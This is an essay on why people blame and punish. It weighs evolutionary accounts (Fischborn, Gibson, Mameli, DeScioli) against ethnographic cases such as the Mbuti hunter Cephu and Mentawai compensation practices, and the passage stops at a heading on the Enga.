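# Why people hold one another responsible: evolutionary and social explanations of blame and punishment

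## What it means to explain responsibility by its uses

A person is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to praise or thank them for it when it was good, or to blame or punish them for it when it was bad. Philosophers have written about moral responsibility since Aristotle, for a long time mainly as part of the debate over free will. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have also asked why people blame, punish, excuse and forgive one another at all, and what purposes these habits serve.

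*Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) starts with one passenger stepping hard on another's toe on a crowded bus. The natural first response is anger. Learning that the bus lurched will usually end the anger, while evidence that the other passenger did it on purpose will make it worse, though the toe hurts just as much. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* quotes a passage in which the British philosopher P. F. Strawson draws the same contrast, using the example of someone treading on a hand. He writes that the pain "may be no less acute" when it happens by accident, but the resentment differs in kind and degree.

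Blaming someone involves more than finding out who caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that they are to blame, even though they caused it. A young child can also cause damage, but most people think the child lacks the capacities that blame presupposes. A *responsibility judgment* is the judgment that it is fitting to blame, praise, punish or reward someone for what they did. A *responsibility practice* is a group's settled ways of blaming, punishing, excusing, forgiving and praising.

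In *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility*, Fischborn (2023) identifies at least four components of negative judgments of responsibility: noticing that someone has broken a norm, wanting to respond, considering that person's state of mind, and considering the circumstances in which a response would take place. Fischborn also distinguishes two things people may mean when they call blame justified. One is that the wrong demands a response, which is the concern behind complaints that a culprit escaped punishment. The other is that someone is permitted to respond, which is the concern behind the presumption of innocence.

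Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for resentment, gratitude, indignation and similar responses to the good or ill will of others. According to Wallace (1994), holding a person responsible just is being subject to resentment, indignation or guilt in one's dealings with them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that two sorts of plea can dispel these emotions. An excuse, such as that the bus lurched, shows that a passenger who is ordinarily responsible had no ill will on this occasion. An exemption removes someone from the practice of holding people responsible altogether, as with a small child, of whom nobody can reasonably demand better.

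When people blame someone, they often have in mind *desert*, which is what a person merits because of what they did, whether or not giving it to them would do any good. Punishment is *retributive* when it aims to give wrongdoers what they deserve rather than to produce later benefits.

### A rough category with several uses

The claim examined here is that people have the rough everyday category "responsible" because it is useful. It helps them settle wrongs, predict from little evidence what others will do next, and change how others act. Genes, teaching, or both may have shaped it.

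*Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* (Gibson, 2026) illustrates two of these uses with one example. Two early humans go after honey. One climbs the tree and cuts down the hive while the other waits below with a hide to catch it. The catcher gets scared and dives away, and the honey splatters on the ground. If the climber scolds the catcher, and the catcher holds steady next time, that is *partner control*, which means changing how a partner behaves by rewarding or punishing them. The climber could also treat the episode as information about the catcher and look for someone steadier. That is *partner choice*, which means staying with good partners and leaving bad ones.

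Gibson thinks earlier accounts missed why intention matters because they focused on control. A catcher who panics and a catcher who steals the honey both leave the climber without a meal, but they would make very different partners in the future.

*An Evolutionary Perspective On Free Will Belief*, published in Science Trends, emphasizes control instead. It proposes that people's judgments of free will may have evolved to track who would respond to blame, so that nobody wastes time and energy reproaching infants or animals. Blaming a habitual cheat whom no reproach will reform is wasted effort if the point is to change the cheat, but sensible if the point is to warn others. Cases like this can show which use explains why people blame.

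Another use of holding people responsible is to settle a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case from the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas. Randy promises Al that he will buy bourbon on the way to the office, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes past the shop. Most theorists hold that people are responsible only if they control what they do and know what they are doing. Randy seems to have had neither control nor knowledge, since he never decided to forget. Yet it seems right for him to apologise, and Al can forgive him.

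This looks less odd if responsibility is partly a device for repairing relationships, because Randy has let Al down and an apology lets them move past it. But someone who explains responsibility by its uses has several to choose from and can find one that fits almost any case, so the explanation needs tests that it could fail.

Many of those tests involve groups, where a persistent problem is the *free rider*, someone who benefits from cooperation without contributing to it. Punishment can remove the free rider's advantage, but punishing takes effort and invites retaliation. This creates an opportunity for the *second-order free rider*, who cooperates but leaves the punishing of free riders to others. *Third-party punishment*, in which the punisher was not harmed by the wrong, is especially puzzling. *Mysteries of morality* (2009) points out that a theory of why people behave well does not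 by itself explain why they want those who behave badly to be punished.

### What would show that a heuristic is at work

A *heuristic* is a quick rule that uses a few cues and works well enough in the conditions that shaped it but errs outside them. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, Cosmides and Tooby (2006) argue that natural selection gave people moral heuristics, which produce intuitions about fairness, punishment, and right and wrong.

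Their most useful example here is the urge to punish free riders. They think the rule behind it uses three inputs: one's own contribution to a joint project, the group's average contribution, and each member's contribution. The urge is stronger towards people who give less than oneself or less than the average. In their account, the rule does not use an estimate of what the punishment will achieve. People pay to punish in games they will play only once, where they are unlikely to gain if the other player reforms, and the benefit they expect from the project does not independently predict how punitive they feel.

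The anthropologist Michael Price found a similar pattern among Shuar men in the Ecuadorian Amazon who had agreed to clear land together for sugar cane. Men who had worked more thought absentees should pay larger fines. The project still failed. The fines were to be deducted from each man's profits after the harvest, so absentees paid nothing at the time. Attendance dwindled until there were no profits, and the fines could not be collected.

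Cosmides and Tooby explain sharing by a different cue, whether a bad outcome came from bad luck or from lack of effort. Foragers often share meat across the whole band but keep most plant food within the family. Hunting depends heavily on luck (Aché hunters in Paraguay come back with nothing four times out of ten), while returns from gathering depend more on effort. A family that shares meat today may well need meat tomorrow. Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues found signs of the same rule in Japanese and American students, who were more willing to share money from an unpredictable source than from a steady one, even when the effort was equal. Bad luck is fairly easy to recognize, and in a small band it was a fair guide to whether help would be returned, which is harder to judge directly.

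If responsibility judgments work like this, we would expect people to rely on a few cues and neglect other information, even information that matters to the supposed use. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a test of this. On the economic theory of deterrence, a penalty should rise as the chance of detection falls. If wrongdoers pay for a harm *H* only with probability *p*, each payment should be *H*/*p*, which is double the harm when half of them escape. Sunstein and his collaborators gave different people the same case with different chances of detection and asked what punitive damages they would award. The chance of detection made no difference to the awards. In a second experiment, a strong majority rejected official decisions to adjust penalties in this way. Ratings of outrage, however, closely predicted punishment ratings.

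*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reports that judgments of wrongness depend largely on what the agent had in mind, but that blame and punishment also depend on the harm that resulted. When the harm is severe, observers infer more carelessness, and they impose harsher penalties even after researchers account for that inference. Praise does not decrease in the same way as blame when a good result was beyond the person's control, and an account of responsibility by its uses ought to explain why.

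People judge one another partly by outcomes they did not control, which philosophers discuss as *moral luck*. Nelkin's definition in *Moral luck* is stricter because it requires these judgments to be correct. Experiments can establish only that people make such judgments.

A heuristic should also succeed in ordinary conditions, which is harder to check. Cosmides and Tooby have in mind bands of roughly 25 to 50 people who knew one another's characters and could easily spot a shirker. Researchers can't observe those bands, but they can study whether groups that punish keep cooperating and whether the cues people use predict who will cheat again.

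Outside those conditions, the errors should lean in a particular direction, not just scatter. Sunstein also reports that people who agree on how outrageous a case is will assign very different sums of money to it, but this scatter arises because they have no shared scale for turning outrage into dollars. Cosmides and Tooby's example of error is rent control, which they think appeals to the urge to help the unlucky but ends up harming them. Their evidence is a comparison of American cities that found more homelessness where there was rent control. This is weak support, because cities with severe housing shortages may be more likely to adopt rent control.

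A believer in retribution can accept Sunstein's result but deny that people made an error in ignoring the chance of detection, on the grounds that it has no bearing on what a wrongdoer deserves. To count as evidence, an error must therefore be a case where the rule fails to produce the effect that supposedly explains why people have it.

Even if people attribute responsibility by quick rules of thumb, it does not follow that responsibility is merely a useful category. People recognise birds by such rules, and nobody concludes this about birds. Someone who thinks responsibility is a real feature of persons can say that people detect it in the same way. The stronger claim under examination is that the category's usefulness explains why people have it, without any further fact for the category to track.

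### Function and motive

"Function" has several meanings, and people arguing about blame often shift between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out the main ones. For the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. *Teleological Explanation* gives Karen Neander's biological version, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system, whatever the part's history, as pistons contribute to a car's ability to carry people. In everyday use, a thing's function is the effect its designer intended.

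A village's fine for missing a work party could have a different function in each sense. The custom may have lasted because villages that had it got their fields cleared. The money may now pay for a yearly feast that helps hold the village together. The elders who introduced the fine may have intended neither effect and wanted only to humble one lazy family.

Used without qualification, *function* here means the effect that explains why a trait or practice exists or persists, whether or not anyone aims at it. This is close to Wright's sense, and anyone who claims a function in this sense must show that the effect does explain the trait or practice. *The strangeness of functions* observes that biologists who give a trait a function often purport to explain causally why the trait exists. Present usefulness does not establish such an explanation, since noses are useful for holding up glasses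 but people do not have noses for that reason.

Function also differs from *motive*, which is what moves a person to punish, such as anger. The function of anger, if it has one, is the effect that explains why people came to have it. An angry person does not need to know about that effect, just as a hungry person does not need to know about nutrition. So whether punishers have deterrence in mind does not settle whether punishment exists because it deters.

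### Where it came from, what it does, whether it is justified

Where a responsibility practice came from, what it does now, and whether it is justified are separate questions. Cosmides and Tooby give a good reason to keep them apart. On their account, selection favoured moral heuristics because they helped the people who had them to reproduce, and any benefit to society was a side effect. We could therefore know the history of blame and still not know whether blame does any good today. A practice with an ugly origin might also do a great deal of good now.

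Two kinds of argument try to use these facts to judge whether our responsibility practices are justified. *Instrumentalism about responsibility* is the view that only their effects can justify these practices, if anything can. The philosopher Moritz Schlick gave a blunt version in 1930, arguing that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom to punish or reward so that the punishment or reward will work. Strawson objected that such views neglect the personal feelings central to blame. An instrumentalist needs to know what blame does now and can ignore where it came from. Origins do matter to a *debunking argument*, which tries to undermine a belief, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, by showing that its cause has no link to its truth.

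Another, older threat to desert is *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. According to Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. If an act was not up to a person, it is hard to see how they could deserve to suffer for it. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, called those who think determinism would undermine blame and punishment "pessimists", and those who think these practices would keep their point "optimists". Compatibilists, who hold that determinism leaves room for responsibility, reply that a person whose choices have causes still chooses, unlike someone acting at gunpoint. Whichever side is right, a scolding may make Randy remember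 the bourbon next time, but that does not settle whether he deserved the scolding.

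## A hunter who cheated his camp

The Mbuti of the Ituri Forest, in the Congo, hunt with nets, which nobody can do alone. The men hang their nets, each about three hundred feet long and four feet high, end to end in a long semicircle. The women and children start perhaps half a mile away and drive the animals towards the nets by shouting and clapping. Some families catch more than others on a given day, but the rules for sharing meat ensure that nobody goes without. A man who sneaks his net in front of the line catches the first of the fleeing animals and leaves fewer for everyone behind him.

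A hunter named Cephu once cheated his camp, and several writers on the evolution of morality have since used the story. It comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who was living in the camp and described the day in *The Forest People*. Peaceful Societies (2015), a university website, dates the fieldwork to 1957.

### One evening in the camp

Cephu was unpopular before the hunt began. He led four or five families who camped a short way from the rest, and he gave nothing towards the molimo, the camp's nightly singing to mourn an old woman. That morning people had heard him say loudly that he was fed up with it. He caught nothing in the first two casts of the nets and accused the women of driving the animals away from him. On the last cast he slipped ahead of the line, set up his net and caught some game, but the others discovered him before he could get back.

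The men came home and sat in silence. The women swore at each other, at their husbands and most of all at Cephu. Kenge, a young man who had been asleep in a hut, came out and shouted that Cephu was an animal and that they should treat him like one. People then calmed down a little and criticized Cephu for camping apart, mistreating his relatives, deceiving people and keeping a dirty camp.

Two of the hunters, Ekianga and Manyalibo, then called everyone together. Nobody offered Cephu a seat, and when he shook one man's chair, the man told him that animals lie on the ground. Cephu said in his defence that he had lost touch with the others and had put up his net where he was when he heard the beaters start. When he saw that nobody believed him, he added that he deserved a better place in the line anyway, because he was an important man and the chief of his own band. Manyalibo replied that the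 Mbuti have no chiefs, so Cephu had better take his band and be a chief somewhere else.

Four or five families are too few for an efficient net hunt. Cephu apologised profusely, repeated that he hadn't known he was in front of the others, and offered to hand over all the meat. People emptied his wife's basket and cooking pot and found the liver she had hidden under the leaves of the roof. He moaned that he would starve, and the women of the main camp imitated his moans. Later a kinsman, Masisi, quietly took him a pot of meat in mushroom sauce, and that night Cephu sat singing with the others.

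Turnbull thought Cephu was unlikely to do the same thing again soon. He also stressed that nobody in such a small group wants to be judge or punisher, so the whole camp shares the job.

Turnbull's account of what he watched in the camp deserves more trust than his account of the hunt, because he had walked back to camp before the last cast and knew of the offence only from what people said afterwards. Science News' *The Forager King* describes him as seeing the best features of humanity in the Mbuti, in contrast to Western civilisation, and an evening of song after a quarrel fits that picture well. But Turnbull also describes them laughing at a small speared animal as it died and kicking their dogs, so he was not hiding everything unpleasant.

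### How typical was it?

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has collected reports of punishment from many foraging societies. According to *Noble Savages*, a Wilson Quarterly review of his book *Moral Origins*, Boehm went through all 339 hunter-gatherer cultures that ethnographers have described, judged 150 representative of our ancestors, and had so far coded 50 of those.

Boehm is interested in *social selection*, which is genetic selection by other people rather than by the natural environment. If groups kill, expel or shun certain people, those people leave fewer descendants, and later generations inherit whatever helped their ancestors stay out of trouble. In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm (2014) argues that this favoured altruism and produced the human conscience, which he treats as a means of staying in good standing with the group, and of cheating a little when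 that is advantageous. A group can exert this pressure easily because each punisher gives up little, even though the target can lose everything.

Of the fifty societies, 24 had reports of a group killing one of its own members for an offence. Of the 45 reports, 21 concerned intimidation and only two concerned stealth, one a theft and the other cheating over the sharing of meat. In a smaller sample of ten societies, all punished theft in some way, but only about half punished cheating or lying. Boehm concludes that people mostly deal with face-to-face cheats by avoiding them.

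So cheats like Cephu are not the typical targets of the harshest punishment. If executions did much to shape human judgment, they did it mainly by removing people who frightened others. Even the evidence for this is weaker than the totals make it look, because 11 of the 21 cases of intimidation involved malicious sorcery. People may accuse a bully of sorcery, but they may equally accuse someone unlucky or disliked, and killing unlucky people does not select for self-restraint.

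### Anger at people who are not angry

While the camp was humiliating Cephu, an old man named Moke sat outside his own hut, twisting strands of vine into a frame for a hat. He had predicted that Cephu would spoil the hunt, but he took no part in the punishment, and Turnbull does not mention anyone objecting to this.

Moke's case poses a problem for an account that the philosopher Matteo Mameli proposed in 2013. Mameli holds that early humans began hunting large game cooperatively around 500,000 years ago, which gave cheats and bullies something worth taking. In his account, anger led others to punish them, but this left the problem of second-order free riders, who let others do the punishing. Mameli proposes that a further layer of emotion solved this problem.

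As Fischborn describes the account, a person who judges that an action is morally required is disposed to feel anger at others who fail to do it and guilt at failing to do it themselves. They are also disposed to feel anger at people who lack this anger and guilt, and to feel guilt if they lack them themselves. The second pair of dispositions is supposed to explain desert. On this account, to regard anger at Cephu as deserved is to be disposed to get angry at people who feel none. If everyone has this disposition, anyone who takes no part in a punishment risks angering the others.

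Fischborn's first objection is that there is little sign of people punishing those who don't punish. Boehm wrote that such punishment "is never mentioned in the hundreds of ethnographies" on his fifty societies, although ordinary punishment appears in them regularly, as do people who abstain from it. Mameli had explained this by arguing that a band has no reason to punish members who support the punishers by watching and disapproving, and that anyone who openly failed to disapprove would damage their reputation. Fischborn replies that Mameli gives no evidence for this expectation, and that in one of Boehm's cases the offender's close associates stood aside and looked neutral, apparently without getting into trouble.

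Fischborn has the stronger case, but not a conclusive one. An ethnographer could easily miss a slight coolness towards someone who stayed at home. Some of Turnbull's details also slightly support Mameli. Masisi took the food to Cephu "quietly". In another case, a young man named Kelemoke slept with his cousin, and the other youths chased him into the forest with spears and knives. Two respected men, one of them Moke, refused to leave their huts to settle the matter. Youths then secretly brought Kelemoke food until he returned three days later. People who hide their kindness to an offender may well expect disapproval. Still, Turnbull reports no penalty for the men who refused to act or the youths who brought the food.

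The second objection concerns what desert means. A judgment that Cephu deserved to lose the meat is about Cephu, and Fischborn finds it implausible to identify that judgment with someone's disposition to be angry at him. For example, someone can think that a thief fully deserves the victim's anger and still admire a victim who forgives the thief and feels none.

Gibson also raises a problem with how the trait could have spread. Anger at people who don't get angry protects punishers once nearly everyone feels it, but the first person to feel it would have picked quarrels with peaceful neighbours and gained nothing.

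### Safety in numbers

Fischborn accepts the second-order problem but solves it differently. Of the four capacities behind responsibility judgment listed earlier, the wish to respond underlies the sense in which a wrong demands punishment, and weighing the circumstances underlies the sense in which someone is permitted to punish. The historical question is how and in what order these capacities came together.

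Fischborn takes the order from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who divides the evolution of human cooperation into two steps. By about 400,000 years ago, early humans were hunting in pairs, with a shared goal and some grasp of each other's roles. From about 150,000 years ago, modern humans began living in larger groups with their own cultures and had to cooperate with people they knew less well.

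One hunter in a pair might grab more than half of the meat. Tomasello thinks a protest ("a simple 'Hey!' or a squawk") would usually have been enough, because the greedy partner had tacitly agreed to the joint project and needed it to continue. An outsider might also turn up after the kill and try to take some. The outsider had agreed to nothing and might fight. Fischborn thinks trouble with outsiders did more to produce responsibility judgment than trouble between partners.

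The demand sense came first, as an aversion to having one's food taken and an urge to attack the taker. By itself this was unstable, since each hunter would do better to let the other fight. Suppose the meat is worth 6 to each hunter. A hunter who drives off the thief alone loses 8, counting the risk of injury, and ends up with −2. If two do it together, each loses only 2 and ends up with 4. If one partner will attack regardless, the other does best to hang back and collect the full 6. But if each attacks only on seeing that the other is ready, hanging back leaves both with nothing, so both should attack.

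In Fischborn's account, the permission sense began as this ability to read whether a partner would join in. It made punishing safer and the punisher harder to exploit. Two people who had just hunted together could already read each other this way because they were used to following each other's intentions. When groups grew, people could no longer check for support with a glance, so they relied on gossip instead. Boehm, drawing on the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, reports that the !Kung of southern Africa gossip intensively when trouble is developing and the group may have to act.

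Much of the evening in Cephu's camp fits this account. People aired their complaints before anyone confronted him, and by the time he arrived, a youth felt safe enough to stay seated while Cephu, one of the oldest hunters, stood. Kenge's outburst fits less well than Fischborn suggests. Fischborn quotes Boehm's version, in which the outburst "broke the ice" and let a consensus form. In Turnbull's version, the women were already cursing Cephu when Kenge came out of the hut. The camp did check its mood before acting, but open criticism had begun some time before Kenge spoke.

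Punishing in a group carries some risk, but the risk is low, as Boehm holds. *Mysteries of morality* summarises Wiessner's study of the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, among whom coalitions of three or more people carried out most punishments. About 8% of these group punishments obviously harmed the punishers, usually by interrupting sharing, and 3% ended in vicious fights. Killing is riskier. Among the Gebusi of New Guinea, the relatives of 82 executed "sorcerers" took revenge on about 5% of the executioners.

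The logic of the two hunters does not fully apply to a camp. When there are only two partners, the thief escapes if one of them stays away, but the camp punishes Cephu even if Moke stays away, and Moke still benefits. Larger groups therefore make it easier to leave punishment to others. They also make taking part less of a burden, so punishers lose little compared with those who stay away, which may be why nobody bothers to punish people like Moke.

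A more serious difficulty is that having support is different from being justified. A lynch mob has plenty of support, and a lone whistleblower may have none. Fischborn complained that Mameli turned a judgment about the offender into one about bystanders, but the permission sense, in its original form, is also about bystanders. Fischborn can fairly answer that this was only how the judgment started, but that doesn't explain how "the others will back me" became "this is right even if the others won't back me".

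Fischborn thinks the account explains why people are quicker to blame than to praise. For example, they more readily call a bad side effect intentional than a good one, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. Among the Ju/'hoansi, Wiessner found moral criticism in 56% of conversations and praise in 7%. A review of experiments found that punishment and reward promote cooperation about equally well, so a difference in effectiveness alone can't explain why blame comes more readily. Fischborn points to the special difficulties of punishing, such as retaliation and offenders who hide what they did. But retaliation seems to be a reason to blame people more cautiously. The better explanation, which Fischborn also mentions, is that overlooking a bully or a cheat could do great harm.

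### Accidents and future partners

Cephu said twice that it was an accident. He probably would not have done so if his camp had cared only about where the net was. Fischborn accepts that people today weigh intentions, but doubts that they did so at the first step. On this view, early hunters may have had some idea of what a thief was thinking, but it would not have stopped them from attacking. Fischborn admits that the account does not explain how intentions came to matter, and offers only suggestions. One is that in a group with a shared culture, breaking a rule on purpose signals that the offender rejects the group's values.

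Gibson thinks this order is wrong, and that our ancestors took intention into account from the time they first judged one another responsible. Gibson borrows a method that Ron Planer and Kim Sterelny used for the evolution of language, which assumes that if our ancestors had a capacity that would have been useful for some purpose, they probably used it for that purpose.

The evidence that our ancestors could tell deliberate acts from accidents before they had morality comes mostly from chimpanzees. In one experiment, chimpanzees who had learned that a marked box held a reward watched an experimenter mark one box on purpose and another by accident. They tended to choose the one marked on purpose. In another, chimpanzees got much less upset when a person offering a grape dropped it than when the person pulled it away. In a third, they copied a demonstrator's deliberate actions but not the accidental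 ones. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, so if both species inherited this ability from that ancestor, it is far older than morality.

Gibson points out that the grape experiment had no condition in which the person dropped the grape on purpose. Dropping a grape and pulling it away are different movements, so the chimpanzees may have been reacting to the movement. The marked boxes and the copying experiment help somewhat, since neither relies on a chimpanzee's annoyance, but they also provide less evidence about anything like blame.

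Judging intention is useful mainly for choosing partners. Gibson imagines a hunter whose spear misses the animal and wounds a companion. An observer who ignored intention would reject the thrower as dangerous and lose a good partner. Gibson also imagines a man who drags home a carcass and tries to keep it all, but has to share it because he can't fight off the others. An observer who looked only at the outcome would think him generous. In both cases, the person's intention is a better guide to what they will do next. Infants seem to judge similarly. In experiments by the psychologist J. Kiley Hamlin, they preferred a puppet that had harmed another by accident to one that had tried to harm another and failed.

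This also gives Gibson a different answer to the second-order problem. People who punish a thief show others that they are worth having as partners, which partly makes up for what they lose by punishing. They may also not need a separate capacity to check for support. Everyone knows that deliberate harm is worse, so a person who sees a plainly deliberate theft can assume that others will accept the punishment. That assumption is less safe when intention is in dispute, as it was with Cephu, and in his case the camp talked first.

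Gibson gets the history of Fischborn's capacities slightly wrong. Gibson says the permission sense appeared only at the second step, around 200,000 years ago, but Fischborn says it began with the pairs of hunters and dates the second step to around 150,000 years ago. The difference matters because a permission sense that arrived so late would have left the earliest punishers open to exploitation for a very long time.

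Fischborn and Gibson disagree partly because they choose different examples. Fischborn's main example is an outsider who takes the meat. People rarely do that by accident, so considering the thief's intention would have changed little. Gibson's is a partner who spoils a joint effort, which partners often do by accident. If early humans faced both, they could have ignored intention when dealing with thieves but paid close attention to it when dealing with partners.

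Gibson has the stronger case on the narrow question of timing. If the experiments are right, even an animal without morality is less annoyed by clumsiness than by teasing. It would be odd for early humans to have lost this tendency and then regained it a few hundred thousand years later.

The Mbuti case fits less well with the claim that partner choice mattered more than partner control. The faults that people listed that evening do sound like an assessment of Cephu as a companion. Yet they had known about most of those faults for a long time and had gone on hunting with him. According to *The Forest People*, shunning rarely lasts, because hunters need one another. Five years after the camp drove Kelemoke out, he was one of its most respected men. Manyalibo's threat to send Cephu away was a threat to choose other partners, but it made Cephu behave. Gibson could reply that early humans had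 more partners to choose from than a Mbuti camp did, but nobody knows whether that is true. Experiments can separate partner choice from partner control far better than one evening in a camp can.

### Judging as a way of taking sides

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think all these accounts start in the wrong place. *Mysteries of morality* separates conscience, which guides a person's own conduct, from condemnation of other people. They suggest that condemnation came first, and that once people were condemning one another, they benefited from a conscience that could predict which of their own actions others would condemn.

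*A solution to the mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) proposes an explanation of what condemners gain, which *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) restates. When two people fight, onlookers often have ties to both and have to choose a side. If they always back the stronger person, the strong learn that they can exploit everyone else. If they back their friends, the two sides tend to be evenly matched and the fight spreads. Onlookers could instead oppose whoever did the more wrongful thing. If they share the same rules, they will end up on the same side, the fight will be short, and no one person will win every time.

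On this hypothesis, the content of the rules matters much less than agreement about them. A rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share could favour opposite sides in the same quarrel, but either would work if people agreed on it. DeScioli therefore expects people to judge actions more than consequences, and to value impartiality even when it disadvantages their friends. He also expects moral rules to vary a good deal between societies, and some of them to be useless or harmful. Cooperation-based accounts do not obviously predict these things. If punishment evolved to protect cooperation, it should concentrate on conduct that damages cooperation.

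Boehm's list of executions contains some evidence for each side. The killings for intimidation fit the view that punishment protects the group. Five killings were for breaking a taboo and thereby "endangering" everyone, and others were for incest, adultery and premarital sex. These are easier to explain if groups can coordinate around almost any rule.

DeScioli and Kurzban also argue against the idea that moral rules are heuristics for people's welfare. Their main example is the footbridge dilemma, where most people say it is wrong to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. A defender of heuristics can say that "never kill" usually does good but gives the wrong answer in odd cases. *Mysteries of morality* argues that a quick rule is only worth having when the full calculation is hard, and here people can easily see that five deaths are worse than one. DeScioli adds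 an experiment in which people were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If the rule against killing were a crude form of altruism, people should have followed it more firmly with brothers, toward whom altruism is stronger, but they followed it less firmly.

This is good evidence against heuristics for welfare, at least in the case of killing. It isn't evidence against the broader idea that people assign responsibility by quick, useful rules. "Side against whoever did the forbidden thing" is itself a quick rule that needs very few cues, though it would be a heuristic for avoiding fights.

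Masisi's behavior is the best evidence that side-taking describes what happened to Cephu. He had ties to both sides, including relatives in Cephu's camp, and began by getting Cephu a chair. But when Cephu said that the molimo was none of his business, Masisi joined the majority and turned on him in front of everyone. However, people also complained about Cephu's personal habits and the state of his camp, which one would expect if they were judging a companion and not just one forbidden action. There were also few true onlookers, because Cephu had taken game from the whole line of nets and nearly everyone who judged him was also a victim. This limits how much the story can support any theory of third-party punishment, including the ones that use it most.

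### What such histories can establish

Mameli, Fischborn and Gibson all describe events that left no direct trace. Archaeologists have found wooden hunting javelins from about 400,000 years ago, and Boehm dates the regular hunting of medium-sized game such as antelope to about 250,000 years ago. Finds like these show what people ate and how they killed it, but not whether anyone listened to an excuse. The dates in these accounts are for hunting and group size, and any link to judgment is a guess. Mameli puts the start of large-game hunting at 500,000 years ago, twice as long ago as Boehm's date for regular hunting.

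Living foragers provide only indirect evidence of how people came to hold one another responsible. The Mbuti of 1957 had the same brains as anyone else, and they used all four of Fischborn's capacities on the night they judged Cephu. Their behaviour can show that the capacities work together in a small camp without courts or police, but not which came first. Boehm's fifty societies are better evidence than one, but most of the reports cover about a century, and someone had to decide which societies resemble those of the distant past.

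"Available and useful" arguments are an attempt to learn more from the existing evidence. Gibson acknowledges that the support they give a historical claim may be "exceedingly weak". A capacity can also be useful and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. These drawbacks are hard to judge for mental abilities, because what feels effortless to us may have taken our ancestors effort.

The argument's claim about usefulness is less secure than its claim about availability. Availability rests on experiments, and better experiments could overturn it, but usefulness rests largely on scenes that the theorist makes up. The story of the wounded companion shows how attention to intention could have helped, but not how often such accidents happened or how many more children an observer had because he judged them correctly. Someone else could make up a scene in which a hunter who listens to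 excuses is cheated again and again, and the method gives us no way to tell which scene was more common.

Gibson's test also admits too many traits. Chimpanzees form coalitions, so some ability to tell whether others would join a fight was probably available early on, and it would certainly have been useful. By Gibson's test, an early form of Fischborn's permission sense was therefore probably there from the start as well. The test is better at ruling traits out. It excludes the anger Mameli describes at people who don't get angry, because that trait would have been useless to the first people who had it.

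Researchers can test the accounts' differing claims about living people without knowing anything about the Pleistocene. They can see whether punishers hold back until they know that others agree, whether people who try and fail to harm someone lose partners even when they go unpunished, and whether onlookers change sides when the agreed rule changes. Gibson's history would be hard to defend if people ignored intention when choosing partners. Evidence that they rely on it would fit his history but also several others, since people could have come to use intention in this way at the second step, or learned it from their elders.

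## Compensation and mediation in two farming societies

Cephu lost his meat but was singing that night with the people he had cheated. His camp had no fixed rule for what a cheat must hand over. Many farming peoples have such rules and argue at length about how to apply them. One explanation is that justice has the distinct function of settling what one side owes the other so that both can cooperate again. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, call this the relation-restoration hypothesis. If it is right, victims should be the ones who press for payment, while outsiders should care more about peace than about making the offender suffer.

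### Paying for wrongs on Siberut

The Mentawai of Siberut, an island off Sumatra, live mainly on the starchy pith of sago palms and also raise pigs and chickens. After a wrong, the offender usually compensates the victim with a *tulou* of pigs, trees, cooking pots or other goods. According to a common saying, one part is replacement and one part is penalty, so someone who steals a pig owes two pigs' worth. The *tulou* is larger if the offender acted on purpose, hid the deed or has done it before.

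Three weeks into a long stay, the anthropologist Manvir Singh skipped a meeting with two brothers, both shamans, about building a house next to theirs. The brothers had put off a hunt and set aside a chicken to sacrifice, and they demanded 200,000 rupiah, about 15 dollars, in compensation. Singh, who describes the incident in *How justice works in a small-scale society*, assumed at the time that the whole community enforced such demands.

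He later concluded that it did not. Singh and Garfield (2022) collected details of 444 wrongs and kept the 302 cases they judged reliable. Offenders paid in 249 of these, and they found no case in which anyone demanded payment except the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives in the victim's clan. Four offenders who refused to pay had property seized, in each case by the victim or the victim's immediate family.

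Of 298 cases of wrongdoing with enough information, 51 (about 17%) led to no payment. The true share is probably higher, because Singh began his interviews by asking about payments that people had made or demanded. The odds of payment were a little over half as high within a clan as between clans.

Outsiders helped to settle quarrels. About half of the cases with information on mediation involved a mediator, and in 53 of the 71 cases with local mediators, the mediator belonged to neither side's clan. People seem to have chosen these mediators because they were shamans or elders, not because they were outsiders.

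In one case, a man named Opa Kerei set a deer trap that killed the only cow in the area, which was worth about ten large sows. About thirty people came to hear the two families negotiate, and two village officials mediated. Opa Kerei admitted fault but said he had not meant to do it and had not hidden it. The owner replied that nobody could hide a dead cow, and that his son had warned Opa Kerei about the trap. He demanded two cows, a chainsaw, pigs, cooking pots and more. The officials suggested dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows, and the owner's eldest son agreed because he wanted good relations with the other family.

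Singh and Garfield left out cases that ended in something other than payment or non-payment, such as those where the victim struck back. This simplified the analysis but removed some of the quarrels closest to a feud. Fitouchi and Singh reviewed the excluded cases and found only one that might count as punishment by an outsider, in which a villager killed a dangerous boar that had burst into the village. The finding about outsiders therefore holds up fairly well, but the sample cannot be used to estimate how often victims choose payment over violence.

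### Village courts among the Enga

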